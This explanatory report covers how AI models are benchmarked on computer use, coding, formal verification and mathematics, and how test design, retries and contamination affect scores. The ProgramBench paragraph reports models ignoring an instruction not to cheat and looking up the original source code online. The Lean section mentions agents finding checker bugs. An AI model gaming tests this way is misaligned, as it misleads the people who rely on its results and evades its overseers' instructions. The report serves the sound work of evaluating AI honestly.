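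The GPT-6 Astra announcement of September 2026 begins with computer use, in which a model looks at the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and looks again. In OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0, a harder version of the OSWorld test, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The scores include partial credit, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks Astra finished. OpenAI also says Astra can accept a change of instructions halfway through a task without losing the original goal, whereas earlier models sometimes treated the new message as an entirely new task. This is an important part of planning, but the announcement supports the claim with examples rather than a score.

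The tests in the GPT-2 paper and the Astra announcement show how far the range has widened.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of test | Predicting text; missing words in children's books; last words of passages; ambiguous pronouns; reading comprehension; summaries; translation; factual questions | Computer use; professional work; coding; academic problems; science and health; cybersecurity; alignment; long texts; abstract reasoning |
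| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | Up to a million tokens in one test |
| Typical output | A word, a short answer or a few sentences | A document, a working program or a long series of actions |

Every GPT-2 test ended after one short response, while many of Astra's tests require dozens of steps, each dependent on what happened earlier. In one of the more obscure tests, the model transcribes printed string quartets. Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on it, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

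However, the new list leaves out some tasks from the old one. Astra's tables have no separate row for translation, summaries or any other kind of prose. The lists also reflect what each company thought worth testing. Radford and colleagues expected GPT-2 to do no better than chance on many practical tasks they hadn't tried.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, the model beat most systems built for the purpose. GPT-2 was also compared with specialized systems on tasks it was not explicitly trained for, but it usually lost.

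### The writing problem in GPT-5.2

A new model can also be worse than an old one, and release announcements rarely mention this. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that users found GPT-5.2's prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman agreed, saying "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said the company had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

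OpenAI had also given writing less emphasis at the launch of GPT-5.2 than at that of GPT-4.5. It presented GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. For GPT-5.2 it stressed spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly, claiming that the faster version had improved at technical writing. The GPT-5.2 announcement did not mention the decline in writing, which users noticed themselves.

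Altman's account is credible because it went against his company's interest, but he gave no measurements, and neglect may not be the only cause. If the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* is right, OpenAI did not train a new base model from scratch for GPT-5.2. Some of what users liked in GPT-4.5 may have come from its pretraining, and tuning a different base model might not have restored it.

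Altman promised later GPT-5 models that he hoped would write much better than GPT-4.5. The first attempt came on 3 March in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026), which has a section on stronger writing. Its evidence is one pair of poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day. GPT-5.2 Instant's version ends by explaining the emotion, with "the tenderness of leaving". The newer one has a chipped blue rail, a dog at a gate and a woman who waves with a letter in her hand, and ends with the sound of a mailbox closing and a mailbox emoji. The newer poem is better, as OpenAI says, but a single pair chosen by the company is very weak evidence. The same page gives percentages for the improvement in factual errors but no measurement of writing, and it compares the new model's writing with GPT-5.2's rather than GPT-4.5's.

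In the Astra announcement, OpenAI says the model follows a user's style and leaves out information the reader doesn't need. Two customers praise its clearer reports and messages. If these customers are typical, this is progress on business prose, and it is relevant to the complaint about unreadable text. But the announcement includes no blind comparison of prose and doesn't mention GPT-4.5.

Anthropic says testers found that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than earlier Fable models. Mowshowitz still uses the cheaper Opus 5.5 to edit his newsletter because he finds it "actively better" for that. This is one writer's preference, but it fits the pattern in GPT-4's English exams and o1-preview's preference test, where prose did not improve as much as technical skill.

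### What developers choose and what only they can see

Developers choose which version of a model to feature in an announcement. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement led with results for o1, which solved 74% of the AIME problems with one attempt per problem, but the public got o1-preview, which solved 45%. The announcement gives the lower figure in an appendix.

Test settings can also differ between the models in a comparison. The GPT-4 report gives scores of 92% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-3.5 on a test of school mathematics. Only GPT-4 wrote out its working, and its pretraining had included some of the test's practice problems. OpenAI disclosed this, but a reader who saw only the two scores would credit the whole gap to the new model.

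Thirteen of the 40 rows in the Astra tables give no score for any other company's model. Some gaps have a good reason. OpenAI says it left Claude Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refused most of the questions. Astra trails at least one competitor in five of the other 27 rows, including three coding tests. One of the five is an overall index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, where Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, although the announcement calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". On a health test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade them.

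GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the new set of software flaws described earlier, largely because of a limit of 300 turns per task, according to a note under the tables. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which makes Astra's 39.0% about three times Sol's score instead of seven.

For these reasons, a developer's comparison of its own models under one setup deserves more trust than its comparison with a competitor's models, and the weaknesses it reports deserve more trust than the strengths. But developers can provide some evidence that outsiders can't, because only a company with access to the training data can search it for exam questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text in the same way and found that, on average, it contained 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in common language tests.

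A developer can also record its predictions before it has results, so that it can't pick a forecast that fits them afterward. OpenAI did this before GPT-4 finished training, using results from much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Outsiders can run their own tests once they have access. ARC Prize tested o1 on its abstract puzzles, using the same software it had used for other models, and found that its scores were modest compared with the impressive ones OpenAI had reported on mathematics and programming. Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. METR, an independent evaluator, had early access to the o1 models but could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities, according to a passage quoted in the forum post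 *OpenAI o1*.

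## Coding tests marked by running the program

To measure a model's coding ability, an evaluator gives it a specification and runs the code it writes against hidden tests. The model's score is usually the share of problems on which its code passes every test. Anyone with the problems and tests can repeat the measurement without relying on the developer's account.

One such problem is to write a Python function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Python counts positions from 0, so the right answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 5 + 7 = 12. If a function counted from 1, the even positions would hold 8 and 1, so it would return 1 and fail.

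The problem comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) because their model had trained on code from GitHub, the main website for sharing software. More than ten public collections on GitHub already held solutions to problems from a single contest site.

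Researchers had often scored code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. But changing one character can break a program, and two programs with almost no lines in common can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often matched the reference text better than correct ones, which is a good reason to run the code instead.

Their model, Codex, had up to 12 billion parameters and was trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. It solved 28.8% of the problems with one try each, while GPT-3 solved none. The researchers had expected Codex to benefit from starting from a GPT-3-style model already trained on ordinary language. Starting this way made training faster but did not improve the final result, possibly because the code dataset was so large.

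### What many tries add

Codex solved 70.2% of the problems when it had 100 tries at each and a single success was enough. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries passes. For each problem, researchers generate n programs, count the c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain only failures.

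Suppose a model writes ten programs and three pass. For k = 1, the result is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten programs and 21 ways to pick five of the seven failures, so the result is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. For k = 8, the result is 1, since any eight programs include at least one that passes. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems.

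Calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ from the 30% success rate gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. They generated 200 programs per problem to get steadier estimates. *PythonSaga* (2024) reports that StarCoder's developers used 200 for open models but only 20 for models they had to access through a company's interface. Twenty programs give a noisier estimate and are too few to calculate pass@100.

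A model can have a high pass@100 even if it fails on nearly every try. Codex had a 17% chance of solving the odd-numbers problem on any one try, and a 0.5% chance on another problem, which asks for a function to undo a simple cipher. With a hundred independent tries, at least one success is almost certain on the first problem and has a 39% chance on the second.

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best try. A user without tests has to find the working program some other way. The researchers measured the difference with a version of Codex that had extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one try and 77.5% when they used the tests to pick from 100 tries. When they instead picked the program the model had given the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. Without the tests, the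 extra tries raised the score by only about 7 points, compared with 40 with them.

The number of tries can even change which model looks better. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists these HumanEval scores:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |
| Code Llama Python 13B (Meta) | 43.3% | 77.4% | 94.1% |

OpenAI's model leads when each model gets one try, and Meta's leads when each gets ten or more. Chen and colleagues found that more random token sampling works best with many tries, because the programs differ more from one another, while less random sampling works best with a single try.

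By May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve about 90% of HumanEval problems in one attempt, so the test was close to saturation. Writing a ten-line function from a clear description is also only a small part of a programmer's job.

### Contest problems and repairs to real software

Contest problems are harder because the solver has to invent a method and then write it down. The APPS benchmark has 5,000 of them for testing, most of which require a whole program that reads input and prints an answer. Early language models solved so few that the APPS paper also reported the share of individual tests passed. Chen and colleagues avoided this second measure, on which a program that always prints "0" can score above zero without solving any problems.

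Contest results can also depend on how many submissions a model is allowed. In its 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that a version trained further for programming placed in the 49th percentile at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, when it had the same limit of 50 submissions per problem as human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold. A year later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

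SWE-bench, released in October 2023, uses real software problems instead of invented ones. It contains 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. The model gets a report or request and the project's code as it was before the change, and has to find and edit the right files. The evaluator then runs the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both before and after, to check whether the model has broken anything. At launch, the best model, Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the tasks.

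Many of the tasks were unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of them and discarded 68%, mostly because the report was too vague or the tests might reject a valid fix. The 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified. The same GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original and 33% on the new version, though some of the increase may have come from removing hard tasks along with bad ones.

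By November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI had released a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The best models at its launch resolved about 23%. The coding table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 does not include any version of SWE-bench.

### Longer jobs and stricter reviewers

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a job at a command line, such as building old software or configuring a server, and tests the state of the machine afterward. The agent may run dozens of commands to finish the job. It can use any method, so the tests must depend only on the outcome.

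FrontierCode tests whether the people in charge of a project would accept the model's work. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects spent over 40 hours on each task. The 150 tasks come from 36 projects. The hardest 100 form a subset called Main, and the hardest 50 form another called Diamond.

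Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would make them reject the change, and less important points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for everything it does well. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the model may change, or have a language model judge the style. If the model writes tests, the evaluator runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.

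One task asks for a function called LOG_WARNING that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, so a test of the output would pass. But if a maintainer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still go to the error output. This counts as a blocker in FrontierCode. Reviewers refuse changes for this sort of defect, even when no user can see it yet.

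At launch Opus 4.8 had the best scores: 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. OpenAI's September figures use version 1.1 of FrontierCode, so they are not strictly comparable with these. They do allow a comparison between models:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 74.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 72.7% | 47.5% |
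| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 67.4% | 50.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44.5% | 69.9% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 73.7% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.1% | 73.8% | 43.6% |

Like FrontierCode, DeepSWE tests changes to existing software, but its tasks need larger edits. Gemini 3.8 Flash is within a point of Astra on DeepSWE but has only a third of Astra's score on Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 beats the older Fable 5 by 11 points on Terminal-Bench but trails it on DeepSWE and FrontierCode. Coding evidently involves several abilities, and a buyer who looked at only one column could easily choose the wrong model.

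On FrontierCode, solutions that fail a blocker get zero and the rest get at most full marks, so the average score can't be higher than the share of runs that clear every blocker. Astra therefore met the maintainers' essential requirements in at least 53.3% of its runs. OpenAI instructed it to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code", which is close to what the maintainers reward. OpenAI says it didn't optimize the instruction for the test, and that users of its coding product get a similar one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models in this version may also run in different software, such as Claude Code or Codex.

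Anthropic says its November model, Claude Fable 5.2, is better at coding than its predecessors and helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

### Rebuilding a program from its behavior

The repair tests all use software that someone else has already designed, whereas *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to design it. The model gets a finished program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, plus the user documentation. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, choosing the programming language and structure itself. The test includes 200 programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. The largest has 2.7 million lines of code.

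To make the tests, Yang and colleagues had an agent run each original program on many inputs and record the program's behavior. The typical program has 770 tests. A model can find the expected answer to any test by running the original program on the same input, but only if it tries that input, so the benchmark measures how thoroughly a model explores unusual cases as well as how well it programs.

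None of nine models fully reproduced any program in the tests that the team published in May 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of a program's tests for 3% of the programs. Full reproduction is a strict standard, since a program that fails one test in 770 counts as unsolved. But the 95% mark can be too lenient, because a rebuilt database that is right 95% of the time would still be useless.

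The number of steps the models took also varied widely. The limit was 1,000 steps and six hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 model calls per program, at a cost of $27, while GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls, at a cost of 33 cents. Nobody could rebuild FFmpeg in 16 steps, so GPT-5.4's score of zero partly reflects how soon it stopped with the default settings and a very simple agent program. All nine models are older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the results describe the models available in spring 2026 rather than at the end of the year.

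Models tended to put everything in one file and write longer functions than human programmers do. The tests don't penalize this, but it probably makes the program harder for a person to maintain.

### When the marking is wrong

Running the code removes most of the judgment from scoring, but someone has to write the tests. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that these scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

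The odd-numbers problem shows how a wrong program can pass. Its three examples are [5, 8, 7, 1], which should give 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3], which should give 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321], which should give 0. A program gets all three right if it adds up every number in the even positions when the first number is odd, and otherwise returns 0. But it returns 9 for [5, 8, 4, 1], where the correct answer is 5. Only a test with both odd and even numbers in those positions would catch the error.

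Tests can also reject a correct answer. A test might require an error message to say "file not found" when the request never specified the wording, and a model that wrote "no such file" would fail. FrontierCode checks for both kinds of fault by trying to get a deliberately bad solution past its criteria, then writing a valid solution that differs from the expected one to see whether it fails. If the tests depend too much on specific names, a language model adapts the tests to the submitted code.

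Lu and colleagues say these precautions work, but they report the improvement inconsistently. In one part of their announcement they claim 81% fewer wrongly accepted solutions than SWE-bench Pro, and in another they claim 81% fewer marking errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks. Cognition also sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check the criteria. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight AI benchmarks and graded one as verified and three as flawed. The other four didn't provide enough information for a verdict.

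A patch can pass every test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers. The evaluator METR had maintainers review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have merged only about half. Unlike human contributors, the models couldn't respond to comments, and a round of feedback might have made many of the rejected patches acceptable. Still, a score of 80% on such a test doesn't mean that a project could accept 80% of the model's changes as they stand.

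Contamination is a particular problem for tests built from public projects, because the human fix is public too. Yang and colleagues tried to measure its effect by making models write in a different language from the original program's, so they couldn't just repeat remembered code. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which is consistent with memorization. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, perhaps because the rule led them to use languages they handled better. The experiment can't show how much the models had memorized, because changing the language also changes the difficulty.

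Models can also look up answers during a test. Yang and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access and told four models not to cheat. A panel of nine language-model judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for finding the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40–57% of these models' tasks, so the exact rates are doubtful. The team kept the internet off for its main results. FrontierCode 1.1 allows ordinary internet use but gives zero to any run flagged for consulting a page with the solution.

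### Proof in place of tests

Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried, so a program can pass a million tests and crash on the next input. Formal verification replaces the tests with a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property for every input. Suppose a program copies text into a space with room for 100 characters. A proof would show that the position for the next character is always below 100 when the program writes there, because the position starts at 0 and the program stops copying when it reaches 100. No text, however long, could then overflow the space.

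Experts used to need years to produce proofs like this for one program of realistic size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

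The project started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for much of the world's open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements that the compiled program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so trying them all is impossible.

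Claude then wrote a proof of each statement in the language of Rocq, a program that checks proofs. Rocq's small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Nobody therefore has to trust Claude or read the proofs, which total 180 million lines according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

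A failed proof can also be useful, because the step that can't be proved sometimes points to a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proofs for those libraries apply to the patched versions, so they don't protect anyone still running the old ones.

The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the chosen fuzz tests reach, running alone in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. It also assumes that the project's mathematical descriptions of Linux and of the RISC-V processor are accurate. Most laptops and servers have other kinds of processor, and a different compiler could turn the same source code into different instructions. The method doesn't always succeed, and Anthropic has published specifications for some programs that Claude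 could not prove safe.

The x86 processors in most servers are harder to describe mathematically. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program on Linux. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 believe it is the first published proof of its kind. They used frontier models under expert guidance, whereas Anthropic emphasizes scale. Like Anthropic, they proved properties of the compiled program instead of its source code, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate the result.

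A more basic limit is that a program can be wrong without crashing. An image viewer that showed a blank page for every photograph could still pass the no-crash proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of the company's own software packages, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They call this good news, but say such a run doesn't yet establish that the code is correct, because the proof applies only to the description and the property that someone chose. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe that specifications need experts, but their point is right. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification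 and also warns that verified systems can still have bugs.

Fuzz tests helped Anthropic with this problem because they gave Claude a clear property to prove. The project went further in at least one case. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. A blank-page program would not meet that standard. But the proof was possible only because the standard spells out what the code should do, and most software has no document that exact.

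## Mathematics checked by answer keys, graders and proof checkers

Most mathematical problems are stated exactly, whereas most software has no exact description of what it should do. There are three ways to mark a model's work in mathematics. A program can compare the final answer with a key, but this doesn't test the argument. A mathematician can read the argument, but can overlook a gap. A proof checker can verify every step, but can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

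### Answer keys

In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the answer is the total, 72. The table compares GSM8K with three harder tests.

| Test | Contents | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School word problems | About 33% (fine-tuned GPT-3, 2021) | 92% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
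| MATH | High-school contest problems | 7% (best model, 2021) | 95% (o1, September 2024) |
| AIME | Harder contest problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024 exams) | 95% (GPT-5, 2025 exams) |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished problems by research mathematicians | Under 2% (every model, November 2024) | 98% on the hardest tier (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

In a July 2025 post that Willison reproduced, an OpenAI researcher listed the first three as tests that models had already saturated. Models saturated FrontierMath in less than two years. On Tier 4, its hardest tier, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5. Most of these figures are multiples of 1/41, so Astra probably missed one problem out of 41.

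OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason to be careful with its scores. But Anthropic's models also did well, so access can't explain most of the progress.

A wrong argument can produce a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4, but the pupil still gets full marks if the answer key contains only the first fraction. A model can likewise try a few small cases, spot a pattern and report the number it suggests, which may be right even though the model has no reason to think the pattern continues.

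### Looking for memorized answers

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so later models may have seen its answers in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K questions word for word tended to drop further, which suggests memorization. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

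*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated many versions with new names and numbers. Several small models scored lower on these, while GPT-4o's average hardly changed. It also added remarks that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered o1-preview's accuracy by about 17 points and the weakest model's by about 65.

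The kiwi error looks like a habit from school problems, where nearly every number has a use. It isn't simple memorization, because the model had to do new arithmetic to make it.

Later models largely overcame the dependence on familiar questions. The AIME has new problems every year, and GPT-5 solved about 95% of those from 2025, although OpenAI says the model's training data ended before the exam. The open problems discussed below are stronger evidence, since nobody had an answer to memorize. They don't show that irrelevant remarks never mislead a model, because research problems rarely contain any.

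### Human graders

Contest problems that ask for a proof need a grader to read the proof. The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six such problems, each worth seven points. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the 2025 problems to leading models within hours of the contest and had experienced judges mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25% and every other model scored under 5%, though some of them could solve most AIME problems.

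The judges found skipped steps, unjustified assumptions and patterns that the models had generalized from small cases. Small cases aren't enough to prove a pattern. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, contestants from more than 100 countries had two days to solve six problems, with proofs that could run to pages, according to Scientific American. OpenAI and Google each entered a general-purpose reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's markers graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its model's proofs.

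*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google's preparation included good solutions to earlier problems and general hints on how to approach the contest. This is much less coaching than a human contestant gets. Not every frontier model reached gold, as xAI's Grok 4 scored only five points, or 11.9%, according to the same article.

MathArena, which ran the 2025 test on the USA olympiad, repeated it with new problems in 2026, and GPT-5.4 scored about 95%. The best models had gone from mostly failing to nearly full marks in a year. This matters more than the rise in AIME scores, because a grader who reads the argument gives few points for an answer guessed from a pattern.

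Research mathematics is hard to check this way, since only a few specialists may be able to follow a proof. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten problems from their own unpublished work, and gave AI systems a week to solve them (eWeek, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). OpenAI, which has strong mathematicians on its staff, first thought an internal model had probably solved six, but later withdrew one and lowered its count to at least five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says it is hard to establish that such proofs are correct without expert review.

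### What a Lean proof is

Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

A Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even relies on a definition of even, which is that a number a is even if a = m + m for some whole number m. If a = m + m and b = n + n, the proof supplies the number m + n and a chain of steps showing that a + b = (m + n) + (m + n). Each step must apply a rule or theorem that Lean already has. If the proof supplied m × n instead, no valid chain would exist and Lean would reject it.

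As in the proofs about software described earlier, a small kernel checks the finished proof. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the result therefore doesn't depend on whether the parts of Lean that construct the proof work correctly. A language model can guess, backtrack and fail many times without making the result less trustworthy.

Proof checkers suit reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and developers began combining the two early. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) presented a prover that solved various high-school problems and two adapted from the international olympiad. According to Lean's timeline, by 2025 a system from Harmonic had reached gold level at that olympiad using Lean, and one from ByteDance had reached silver.

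In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has promoted Lean for years, warns that "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems. He sets out four questions to ask about a proof, starting with whether the formal statement matches the theorem. One of his examples is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a whole number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

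A mistake of this kind, easy to see in two lines, is hard to find in thousands. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. To know what Axiom proved, a reader has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

His second question is whether the code compiles, and checking that can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

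The third question is whether the code proves the theorem it is said to prove. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks authors to use only Lean's standard axioms, because anyone who can add an axiom can assume the result.

The last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. AI agents have become good at finding such bugs, and Lean's creator dealt with several in August 2026. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one response, a new checker called con-leche that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two aren't wholly independent. Users can also run several other checkers, which are written in different programming languages and are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI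 agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems, all from a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as covering special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

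OpenAI chose which problems to try, but mathematicians had posed them, some decades earlier. A 6% success rate is remarkable on problems that specialists had failed to solve, though it would be very poor on exercises. A different list of problems could give a very different rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 6% with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

OpenAI had previously left out the number of attempts, which is important. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, reported results on ten long-open problems, but Willison (2026) noted that the paper didn't disclose how many others the company had tried.

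The results were also cheap to produce. The average one used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from one prompt to one agent. But OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the other prompts contained.

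One of the most surprising results was a faster Fourier transform, the calculation that splits a signal, such as a sound recording, into its frequencies. Phones and medical scanners use it constantly. A direct calculation on n samples takes about n² steps. The fast method from the 1960s takes about n log n, which for a million samples means some 20 million steps instead of a trillion. The model found a method that takes fewer than n log n steps for large enough n, and another for multiplying whole numbers. The improvement is tiny. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, puts the new running time at about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 and expects no practical use soon. The result matters because nobody had beaten n log n in some sixty years.

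OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that ruined an argument, and the other two depended on a construction in that paper. Within four days, 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

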